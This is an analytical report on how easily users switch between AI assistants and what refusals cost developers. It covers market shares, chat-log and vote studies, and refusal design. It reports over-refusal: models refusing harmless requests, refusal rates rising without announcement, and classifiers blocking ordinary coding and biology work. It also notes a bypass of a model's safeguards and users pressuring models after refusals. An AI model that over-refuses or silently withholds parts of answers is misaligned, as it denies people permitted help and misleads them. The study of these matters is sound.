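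| Cost | What the user loses by moving | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Answers that take the user's circumstances into account | Have users rate a new assistant's answers with and without their imported memory |
| Chat history | Old conversations to search or continue | Count how often users reopen conversations more than a week old |
| Subscription | The rest of the paid period, or a second fee | Find the share of users who pay and how long their plans have left |
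| Habit | Time spent learning another product | Offer users money to use a rival for a month and see how much they ask for |
| Tuned prompts | Instructions written to suit one model | Run saved prompts on the new model and count how many need rewriting |
| Company integrations | Connections to internal software, staff training and security approval | Record the hours of work and the weeks until the new system is in full use |

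The cost of a subscription is usually small. Someone who abandons a $20 monthly plan halfway through loses $10. Most users do not pay. Even at Anthropic, which has the best record of turning users into subscribers, only 13 per cent pay, according to Sensor Tower figures quoted in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026).

It is harder to measure how much the loss of memory keeps people from switching, because people with long histories are also the people who like the product most. They would probably stay longer even if memory were worthless. A developer that wants to attract a rival's users can avoid this problem by offering a memory import to a random half of its new users. If many more of that half than of the other half are still using the product three months later, missing memory was a substantial obstacle.

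### Moving memory and chat history

Two developers made such moves easier in March 2026. At the start of the month, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to free users and made it simpler to import context from other chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Claude was gaining users rapidly after a policy dispute, and Anthropic wanted to keep them.

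Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* supplies a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant to get a list of every stored memory, including personal details, current projects and instructions about tone, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key facts and stores them as separate entries. Users can also export their memories from Claude by asking for them in a chat.

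The copy may be incomplete. Anthropic calls the feature experimental, and Claude's memory focuses on work, so it may not keep unrelated personal details. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a divorce could therefore lose more than someone who uses it for spreadsheets. The method also relies on the old assistant to list everything it has stored.

Google launched a similar memory import on 26 March, along with a way to move whole conversations. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) explains that users can upload a ZIP file of chats from another provider, then search and continue them in Gemini. At launch, Google excluded business accounts, users under 18 and everyone in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

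Moving conversations takes longer than moving memory because the user first has to wait for an export file. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* warns that the export can take up to seven days to arrive and that the download link expires after 24 hours. A user annoyed by a refusal may have calmed down before the file arrives. But users don't need their history to take one refused request elsewhere, so the delay does little to prevent leakage.

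The new provider also gains data. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models, according to its page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. A user who switches can therefore give a rival a year of chats with the old assistant, which weakens any advantage the old provider had from data feedback.

#### The law on moving chat data

European law gives people some rights to move their data. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets them take personal data to another provider, but only if the first provider was processing it on certain legal grounds. The Digital Markets Act goes further for the large platforms it designates as "gatekeepers". As *EU digital laws* explains, a gatekeeper must provide the data free of charge, whatever its legal ground for processing it, and must give continuous access, which would let a user keep two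 services up to date.

It is unclear how far data-portability rules will reach AI assistants. In February 2024, the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, was asking whether data should be portable between language models (Gil and Newman, *ChatGPT 'memory' mode raises data-portability questions from EU's Vestager*, 2024). More than two years later, DTI, an organisation that promotes data portability, was still waiting to see whether the Digital Markets Act would lead to portable conversation histories (*Our regular regulatory roundup*, 2026). In the United States, Utah and South Dakota have passed laws requiring direct transfers between services, but these cover social media.

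The technical obstacles to switching are small. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* points out that prompts, memories and projects are essentially plain text, and that most chatbots already let users export them. Connections to other services don't carry over, so a user who had linked an assistant to an email account would have to link the new assistant too.

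Google and Anthropic built their import tools without a legal requirement because each expected to gain users. A market leader has less to gain from imports and more to lose from exports, so a legal duty would matter most if the leader stopped cooperating. Easy imports can also help a strict challenger attract people who prefer its policy.

### How many people use more than one assistant

Someone who already uses two assistants has done most of the work of switching, but most people use only one. According to *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the July brief on the American market from the app-analytics firm Apptopia, 86 per cent of chatbot app users used one in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two, and 3 per cent used three or more.

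To count as a user, a person had to open the app at least five times in a month. Looser definitions give higher numbers. Apptopia's February brief, which counted anyone who had opened an app once, put the share using at least two apps at about 20 per cent. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reported that, in a survey that month, 44 per cent of American adults said they ever use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Copilot and smaller shares four other chatbots. These shares add up to 116 per cent, so if a little over half of adults use chatbots at all, the average user has tried about two.

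The strict count best shows how many people divide their work between assistants. The loose counts are better for judging leakage, since a person who opens Grok twice a month may be using it for the two requests that ChatGPT refused. All the app figures miss people who use one assistant on their phone and another on a computer at work.

Apptopia estimated in its June brief that 3.7 per cent of ChatGPT's American app users also used Claude in May 2026, while 65.8 per cent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT. Some asymmetry is inevitable, because people who use both apps make up a larger share of the smaller app's users.

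But the two percentages together imply that Claude had about one-eighteenth as many users as ChatGPT, whereas Apptopia's other estimates, of daily users in April, give Claude about a third as many. The 3.7 per cent may therefore be too low.

Even so, if Claude declines a request that ChatGPT accepts, about two-thirds of the affected users already have ChatGPT and can turn to it within seconds, whereas most ChatGPT users refused by a stricter ChatGPT would first have to install another assistant. A small strict provider should therefore expect to lose a larger share of refused requests to rivals than a large one would, even if neither loses an account.

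#### What happens after someone installs a rival

Apptopia also compared how long people spent in their old assistant during the 30 days before and the 30 days after they downloaded a new one. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT afterwards. In the other three pairs it studied, time in the old app rose: Claude's users spent longer in Claude after adding ChatGPT, and Grok's users spent longer in Grok after adding either of the other two.

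This is only weak evidence that a second assistant is usually harmless to the first, because the measure is the average time per *daily active* user, which leaves out anyone who doesn't open the old app on a given day. Suppose an app has ten users, five who spend 10 minutes a day in it and five who spend 30, for an average of 20 minutes. If the five light users leave, the average rises to 30 minutes while total use falls by a quarter.

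People may also download a second assistant because they are becoming keener on AI in general, and their use of the first would then have grown anyway. A better test would compare them with similar users who did not download anything, and count the days they did not open the old app. The 13.5 per cent fall is still informative, since neither problem would tend to produce one. It suggests that a good rival can take a noticeable part of a user's time within a month, even if the user keeps the first account.

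### Companies that buy through an API

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. For them, switching can be as simple as changing a line in a settings file, or it can require months of testing.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their use stabilised within weeks. Some releases mainly took business from competing models, while others mainly attracted new users. Apps commonly used several models at once. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for providers to keep some customers and some control over prices, even though the technology changes fast.

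OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most, because people who want only one company's model have little need for a marketplace. A bank that has built Claude or GPT into its customer service may switch much less readily. But the study shows that, unlike most phone users, software customers keep several models in use once the technical barriers are low.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) offers a way to measure those barriers. It studies open-weight models, which several companies may host. A host can serve a request only if it supports the right protocol, can handle text of the required length, and is available at the time. For each of a customer's requests, the number of hosts that meet all three conditions shows how freely that customer can switch. Those hosts may still give answers of different quality. To apply the method to refusals, one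 would also have to check whether the alternative model answers the request, and whether its answer is good enough.

Switching costs may deter a company from moving all its work to another model, but not from moving only the requests its current model refuses. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 a month on an API, and testing its software with another model would cost $30,000 in staff time. A rival that is 10 per cent cheaper would save it $2,000 a month, so switching would take 15 months to pay off. Suppose also that the current model refuses 1 per cent of the firm's requests, and employees spend $4,000 a month handling those by hand. If the firm can test a second model on just those requests for $5,000, it recovers the cost in less than two months. The stricter provider then keeps 99 per cent of the firm's requests, and the second model handles the rest.

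Business customers also differ from consumers in which assistant they favour. According to Apptopia's June brief, Claude had about 17 per cent of the American consumer app market and a much higher share among businesses. A developer therefore cannot use consumer figures to estimate how many of its business customers would leave, or business figures to estimate how many consumers would.

### Why market shares move when most people use one assistant

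Even if 86 per cent of people use only one assistant, market shares have changed quickly. Apptopia's March brief found that ChatGPT's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57 to 42 per cent in the United States between August 2025 and February 2026, and from 73 to 57 per cent worldwide. Its September brief found that Claude's share of American daily users rose from 1.3 per cent in December to 16.6 per cent in July, then slipped to 14.4 per cent in August.

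The size of the change depends on what one counts. Sensor Tower counts people who use an assistant on the web or in an app, while Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) counts visits to websites. The marketing firm Graphite counts sessions, or each time someone opens the website or app, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| What the firm counts | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
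|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits worldwide (Similarweb) | May 2026 | about 53% | 27–28% | about 9% |
| Daily users of phone apps in the US (Apptopia) | April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Sensor Tower's market shares appear to be based on the sum of every assistant's users, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports more than 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives the same total, about 2.4 billion. If 100 million ChatGPT users each added Claude and kept using ChatGPT as before, ChatGPT's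 share would fall by about two percentage points even though it had lost no users.

The gap between 46 and 81 per cent suggests that many users of other assistants open them only occasionally. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, or about 56 for each monthly user Sensor Tower counted in May, while Gemini had at most 12 per monthly user. This comparison combines two firms' estimates from different months and may leave out people who use Gemini through other Google products. But it fits Apptopia's finding that far more people have tried a second assistant than use one regularly.

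#### Growth, and some real losses

Much of the change in market share comes from growth in the market. Similarweb found that ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 76 to 53 per cent in the year to May 2026, while its number of visits stayed roughly flat. Total visits must therefore have grown by about 43 per cent, and visits to rivals must have nearly tripled. Gemini gained most of the share that ChatGPT lost, helped by its place in Google Search and on Android phones. Someone who starts using an assistant already on their phone faces no switching cost.

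On American phones, by contrast, ChatGPT had 12 per cent fewer daily users than at the start of the year, according to Apptopia's June brief. In a market of constant size, that loss alone would have reduced its share from 45.3 per cent in January to about 40 per cent. Its actual share in April was 38.1 per cent, so growth elsewhere cannot explain most of the fall in share. Some of the lost daily users may still open ChatGPT once a week.

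A product's share can also rise while it loses users. In June 2026 ChatGPT's number of daily users fell by 1.7 per cent, but its share of American daily users rose for the first time in eleven months because rivals lost more.

#### One assistant at a time

People who use only one assistant may still be able to leave it easily. Adam Blacker, who writes Apptopia's briefs, suggests that most people don't need a second one because the products are very similar and competitors soon copy any improvement. That similarity also makes it easy to switch. Even if only 3 per cent of users switch each month, about 31 per cent will have switched at least once within a year, assuming everyone is equally likely to do so.

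Some people are more likely to switch than others. In its May brief, Apptopia grouped Americans by how often they use AI apps of any kind. About 68 per cent of the most frequent users were still in that group a month later, and almost none stopped using AI altogether. Half of the least frequent users stopped in any given month, and about a quarter of all lapsed users came back each month.

The data don't show which app people chose when they returned. But someone who returns after two months with little stored history can choose almost as freely as a new user, and can pick whichever assistant is most prominent or has the best reputation that week. Casual users can therefore shift market shares quickly while heavy users stay put. A developer should estimate the effect of a stricter policy separately for the two groups, because heavy users have higher switching costs but also meet more refusals.

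First-time users are becoming less important, at least in the United States. Apptopia's August brief reported that about 43 per cent of American phone users had never used a chatbot app, the same share as in its June brief. Worldwide downloads of the most popular chatbot apps were about 2 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier.

An established product can lose most of its users despite switching costs. The number of Americans using Microsoft's consumer Copilot app daily fell from 1.1 million in March 2026 to 181,000 in July, before the company merged the app with its business version.

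Users who can switch easily do not necessarily end up with the laxest assistant. Grok held 15.2 per cent of American daily app users in January 2026, its highest share so far. Between April and June its daily users fell by 28 per cent, and a growing proportion of those who remained also used ChatGPT or Claude. Its downloads rose again in August after xAI released a new model. Users may have left for reasons unrelated to refusals, including the scandal over "undressing" images, but Grok's laxer rules were not enough to keep them.

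## Measure what a refusal costs, and how its form changes the cost

Estimating the cost *c* in the earlier inequality requires looking at how users react to a refusal, because market shares depend on too many other things. Some users rephrase the request, some drop it, some close the chat, and a few may cancel their account. Researchers have studied these reactions through chat logs, votes and surveys, and the cost looks much larger in the votes than in the logs.

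### Compare refused and answered versions of the same prompt

Simply comparing refused and answered conversations can exaggerate how many users refusals drive away, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model does. Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap was 3 points among similar prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, reports both figures and explains how to compare similar prompts.

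The method relies on chance. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. If only chance decides which user gets the refusal, any systematic difference in what users do next is an effect of the refusal. The analysis has four steps:

1. A second language model reads the first reply in each conversation and labels it as a refusal or not.
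2. The log shows whether the user then sent another message.
3. Software turns the user's first message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and OpenAI's moderation tool gives it a risk score. Kireyev keeps only messages that score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.
4. Kireyev compares refused messages with answered messages that are similar in meaning and risk.

The simplest form of the comparison pairs near-duplicate requests. In one pair, two users asked Vicuna-13b, another open chatbot, for the same violent gangster's speech. One user left after it refused, and the other continued after it complied.

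The main estimate uses every conversation, not just the close pairs. One statistical model uses the message to predict how likely the user is to continue after an answer, and another predicts how likely a refusal is. Ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, opened with the same request for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. In one of the refused conversations, the predicted chance that the user would continue after an answer was 29 per cent. The user left, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 29 percentage points.

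The user who got the story also left, although the predicted chance of continuing was 37 per cent. This suggests that predictions for such requests are too high, which the method corrects for. Combining all 36,410 conversations with that model gives a loss of 13.4 points.

### What users did next

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, using conversations from two datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected on a public demonstration site in 2023, and WildChat was collected between 2023 and 2025 from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Of the 19 combinations of model and dataset, which Kireyev calls cells, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate.

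| Model | Conversations | Change in the share of users who wrote again (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
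| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

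In seven of the 13 cells, a refusal clearly made users less likely to write again, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six show no clear effect. GPT-4o appears twice with quite different losses, so the loss depends on the users as well as the model.

The losses look larger as proportions. Kireyev's checks for labelling errors imply that a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 24 to 51 per cent in those seven cells. For GPT-4o on risky prompts, the share fell by 2.9 points, from about 10 to 7 per cent, implying that more than a quarter of the people who would have continued did not. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, it fell from about 31 to 21 per cent.

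Even so, few conversations ended because of a refusal. In the general sample for GPT-4o, the model refused a risky opening message in 540 of 14,848 conversations. A loss of 7.6 percentage points on those 540 is about 41 conversations, or 0.3 per cent of the total.

#### Could something else explain the losses?

The comparison fails if an unmeasured feature of the prompt affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays. For example, people trying to trick a model into breaking its rules may use wording that makes a refusal more likely, and may also leave sooner.

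Kireyev calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the results. In six of the 13 cells, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts. Two of those six are Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, where the main estimate shows no clear loss. So four of the seven clear losses meet that threshold, including those for the March 2023 GPT-4 and for GPT-4o on general traffic.

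Labelling mistakes are another risk. When Kireyev relabelled the conversations with a different classifier, all seven estimates stayed negative, but the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer distinguishable from zero.

#### Users who write again to push back

Users who write another message may not have accepted the refusal. Across the 13 cells, 58 per cent of the follow-up messages with any text repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model. The table therefore probably understates the loss of satisfied users.

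Persistence also explains the positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. There, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message made the model try again, and it often produced what it had just refused.

#### What the estimates leave out

The method measures whether a conversation continues, which is weak evidence of whether the user keeps the account. Someone who closes a chat in annoyance may return the next morning. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45 per cent of long-term departures. Because that figure covers only people who left, it does not show what share of users leave after a failed exchange, which is what a developer needs to know.

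The models are also old, and their users included many enthusiasts and testers. The newest model in the table, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025 and shows almost no effect. The loss shrank with each of the three GPT-4 releases, although their users may have changed too.

The method also works only where a model refuses some prompts and answers similar ones. Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68 per cent of risky prompts, because its refusals were too predictable. If a developer introduces an outright ban on erotic fiction, its users will learn that retrying is pointless, and they may react differently from people who met an occasional refusal.

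The trial described earlier, which applies a stricter policy to 1 per cent of users, would measure departures directly. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't change what the model refuses. It can instead run Kireyev's analysis on its own logs, and the labelling costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

### Votes against refusals

Refusals look far more damaging on Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch (2025) analysed almost 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which separates ethical refusals, where the model objects to the request, from technical ones, where it lacks the ability or information to help.

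| Response | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal response | 36% | |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal responses won less than half the time partly because voters can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did better when the prompt was plainly sensitive, such as one involving illegal activity, and when they were detailed and addressed the request.

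Votes are a poor measure of whether users will leave over a refusal. A voter sees the refusal next to an alternative that may be exactly what they asked for, and loses nothing by choosing it. In an ordinary chat, the user sees only the refusal and would have to try another assistant to find out whether it would help. Leaving for good would also mean giving up everything else the first one does well.

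A vote also records which response someone prefers, but not by how much. If every voter slightly preferred an answer to a refusal, refusals would lose every comparison, yet perhaps nobody would change assistants because of them.

Votes do matter to a developer that wants a high ranking on such sites, but the effect of refusals depends on how often it refuses. If it refused 2 per cent of prompts on ethical grounds and each refusal cut its chance of winning from 36 to 8 per cent, its overall win rate would fall by about half a percentage point.

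Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site, now called LMArena, to model market shares. They found that proprietary models refused more than open-source ones but still had larger shares because their answers were better. Strict policies did help weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Similarly, in Sasaki and Langbort's model, a better product allowed the dominant platform to be strict. But the modeled shares reflect which answers people would choose on a voting site and don't account for switching costs or habit.

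### How often ordinary users meet a refusal

In Kireyev's general samples of WildChat logs from August 2024 to July 2025, GPT-4o refused in 4.2 per cent of its replies, GPT-4o-mini in 5.7 per cent and GPT-4.1-mini in 1.9 per cent. Most people probably meet fewer refusals, because between 39 and 82 per cent of the opening messages in those samples had a risk score above 0.01, and the count includes refusals for lack of ability.

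Dai, Lurie and colleagues came closer to measuring over-refusal in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics, a request few refusal policies would forbid. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, and GPT-5 refused less than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication. Users can therefore face a stricter assistant even when the developer's published policy has not changed.

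Models refuse far more often when a request is clearly harmful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The models complied fully 17 per cent of the time and partly 4 per cent. Full and partial compliance together ranged from 8 per cent for the strictest model to 38 per cent for the most lenient.

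An average refusal rate doesn't show how many users it affects. Suppose 100 users make 50 requests each in a month, and the assistant refuses 2 per cent of the total, or 100 requests. If the refusals fall at random, about 64 users meet at least one, and most of them can easily tolerate it. If the refusals are split evenly among five users, each has 20 of their 50 requests refused, or 40 per cent. Only those five then have a reason to leave, but it is a strong one. A developer should therefore measure how many users meet refusals and how often, as well as the share of requests it refuses.

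### Lower the cost without changing the policy

A developer that has decided what to refuse can still choose how to refuse. It can apply its policy with fewer mistakes, offer part of an answer, explain itself, treat groups of users differently, or hand a request to another model. Most of the evidence on these choices concerns how people feel about a refusal or how often refusals occur, and little of it shows whether users stay.

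#### Fewer mistaken refusals

Over-refusals are the obvious place to start, because they deny users help that the developer never meant to withhold. One way to reduce them is to train a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look alarming. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that many models reason about safety only as a "rubber stamp", settling on a refusal early and never examining whether the request is dangerous.

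Their training method scores the model's private reasoning separately from its final answer. On harmful prompts, the model earns points for exploring a harmful interpretation in its reasoning and for giving a safe final answer. It also trains on harmless prompts, where it earns points for being helpful. They hope that a model that has worked out what harm would involve can recognise when a request is harmless.

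The resulting model, SEAR, had the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that Kim and Kumar tested. With 1.5 billion parameters, it performed about as well as a rival model with 7 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so the method may not work as well on a leading assistant. The method also deliberately produces harmful text in the model's reasoning, which a developer would have to hide from users. An early version produced harmful reasoning even for harmless prompts, which made its answers less helpful.

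Some over-refusals come from classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who slips slightly past the classifier still gets nothing dangerous. Unlike simple mistakes, these over-refusals add some safety.

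The margin can burden users. After researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related interruptions by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most, while virology and drug design remained off limits. The drawback is that, with a narrower safety margin, the next trick that gets past the classifier is more likely to reach something harmful.

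#### Partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether part of an answer is better than none. In the study, 480 Americans rated 3,840 responses to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Each participant played a role, such as someone who wants classic jokes for a light-hearted book or someone who wants them to offend people.

The chatbot then either complied fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

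- **Direct refusal**, with no reason given.
- **Explanation**, where it refused and said why.
- **Redirection**, where it refused and offered related help.
- **Partial compliance**, where it gave general information without the usable details and never mentioned that it was holding anything back.

Participants liked full compliance best. Among the refusals, partial compliance had the smallest negative effect on measures such as satisfaction, helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again. Its effect was less than half that of a direct refusal, with explanation and redirection between the two.

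Willingness to use a chatbot again is closer to retention than a vote is, but it is only a stated intention. The participants were also acting out someone else's request and read a single prepared reply. A person who really needed the missing details might soon notice the answer was useless.

A more serious drawback of the study's version of partial compliance is that it hides the refusal. A user who doesn't realise an answer is incomplete won't look for a better one elsewhere, so the tactic might reduce leakage. But it misleads people, including those with a legitimate need. Once they find out, they have reason to doubt the assistant's other answers.

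OpenAI's approach, which it calls safe completions, can give part of an answer and say openly what is missing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 this way. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. GPT-5 learned to judge its own answer. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earned

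reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the overview. If no useful part of the answer is safe, it can still earn a reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives.

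OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. It also compared two smaller models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. In both comparisons, safe completions made answers more helpful and made the remaining failures less severe. They also improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

The main measure of helpfulness was a score from another AI model, so these results do not show that users were happier. Some of the gain may also come from a laxer policy, because OpenAI changed its rule on illicit activity at the same time. The old rule led models to refuse anything close to instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one allows general information that would not materially help someone cause harm.

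Some users, such as hobbyists, can also get less help from GPT-5 than they did from o3. In one example, o3 gave full technical details when someone asked in neutral terms how to ignite fireworks remotely, but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request was neutral, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers instead.

GPT-5's reply in that example resembles Zheng and colleagues' redirection more than their partial compliance, because it openly declines part of the request. Participants responded less favorably to redirection than to partial compliance, so an honest partial answer may preserve less goodwill than the headline result suggests.

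In both studies of model behaviour, few models gave partial answers by default. Zheng and colleagues found that the reward models used to guide training often ranked partial compliance last. Li and colleagues found that in 39 per cent of refusals, the model did none of the original task but offered a safer alternative, such as related information.

#### Explanations

Explaining a refusal is easy, but it seems to help only when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*," had 599 people rate a series of 18 question-and-answer exchanges. Depending on the group, the AI never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, and it either gave a reason or did not. Giving reasons made people more satisfied when refusals were occasional but made no difference when they were frequent. Even with reasons, average satisfaction was slightly lower with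 occasional refusals than with none.

Participants also preferred a false answer to a refusal, although they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. The AI's occasional refusals did not make them trust its other answers more, so a developer should not expect users to see refusals as a sign that the AI is careful.

The refusals in that study were prompted by missing or conflicting information, and people may take a policy refusal more personally. In Li and colleagues' test, 70 per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could do, 6 per cent cited the company's rules, and 23 per cent gave no reason. An ethical reason can sound like an accusation to someone with an innocent purpose. This may partly explain why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones in Pasch's data, although the two kinds also respond to different prompts.

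Long refusals may do less damage than short ones. In chat logs for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev found a loss of 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones. The requests that drew long refusals may also have been different, so length alone may not explain the gap.

The drawback of a precise explanation is that it shows users what to change. Most people who write again after a refusal are trying to get the same thing, and some will use the explanation to disguise the request. A developer can limit this by naming the type of content it won't provide without describing how it detects such content.

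#### Age tiers

Age tiers such as the teen version of ChatGPT spare adults the stricter rules if the developer can tell who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the company automatically places people in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version also has its own rules on relationships, such as a ban on ChatGPT using romantic language or terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

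OpenAI's system estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use ChatGPT, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. It will sometimes make mistakes, and even a low error rate can affect many adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90 of them but also places 5 per cent of the 900 adults in the teen tier. That tier then contains 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of its users are there by mistake.

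Those adults can get out by proving their age, which LatestLY says involves sending a selfie to an outside company, Persona. Some will prefer to open a rival assistant, particularly if they wanted to discuss something private. OpenAI accepts this kind of trade-off. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

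The system can also mistake a teenager for an adult and apply the adult rules, which weakens the protection. The Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found weaknesses in age checks and delays in enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, so it does not show how well the new tier works.

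Age tiers could also let a developer relax its rules for adults. LatestLY describes age prediction as a prerequisite for the adult mode that OpenAI later shelved.

#### Verified access

Some requests are dangerous from most people but routine for a few professionals. A developer can refuse these requests by default and make exceptions for people who prove who they are. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. At launch, only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives professionals in that field access to Claude models with looser limits on biology.

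This could retain a small number of valuable customers. A drug company has little reason to pay for a product that refuses its main task. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Verification takes time, however, and a student or an independent researcher may lack the credentials to pass. It also checks who people are, which is only a rough guide to what they intend. And a developer has to build the verification system before needing it. When the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

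A milder version requires no paperwork because it uses information the developer already has. Anthropic says it is reducing mistaken blocks in its Opus 5 and 5.5 models partly by using "trust signals" from each account. That should help established users, but new users, who can most easily choose a rival, have no record.

#### A weaker model for sensitive requests

Fable 5 passes many sensitive requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request, for example, Claude Opus 5 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which may be slight for an everyday health question. Anthropic says this arrangement let it release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for better safeguards.

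Routing a request to a weaker model works only when the danger comes from the model's ability. A weaker model may be unable to help design a pathogen, for example. Routing doesn't help if the developer objects to the content itself, such as erotic fiction, because a weaker model can write that well too.

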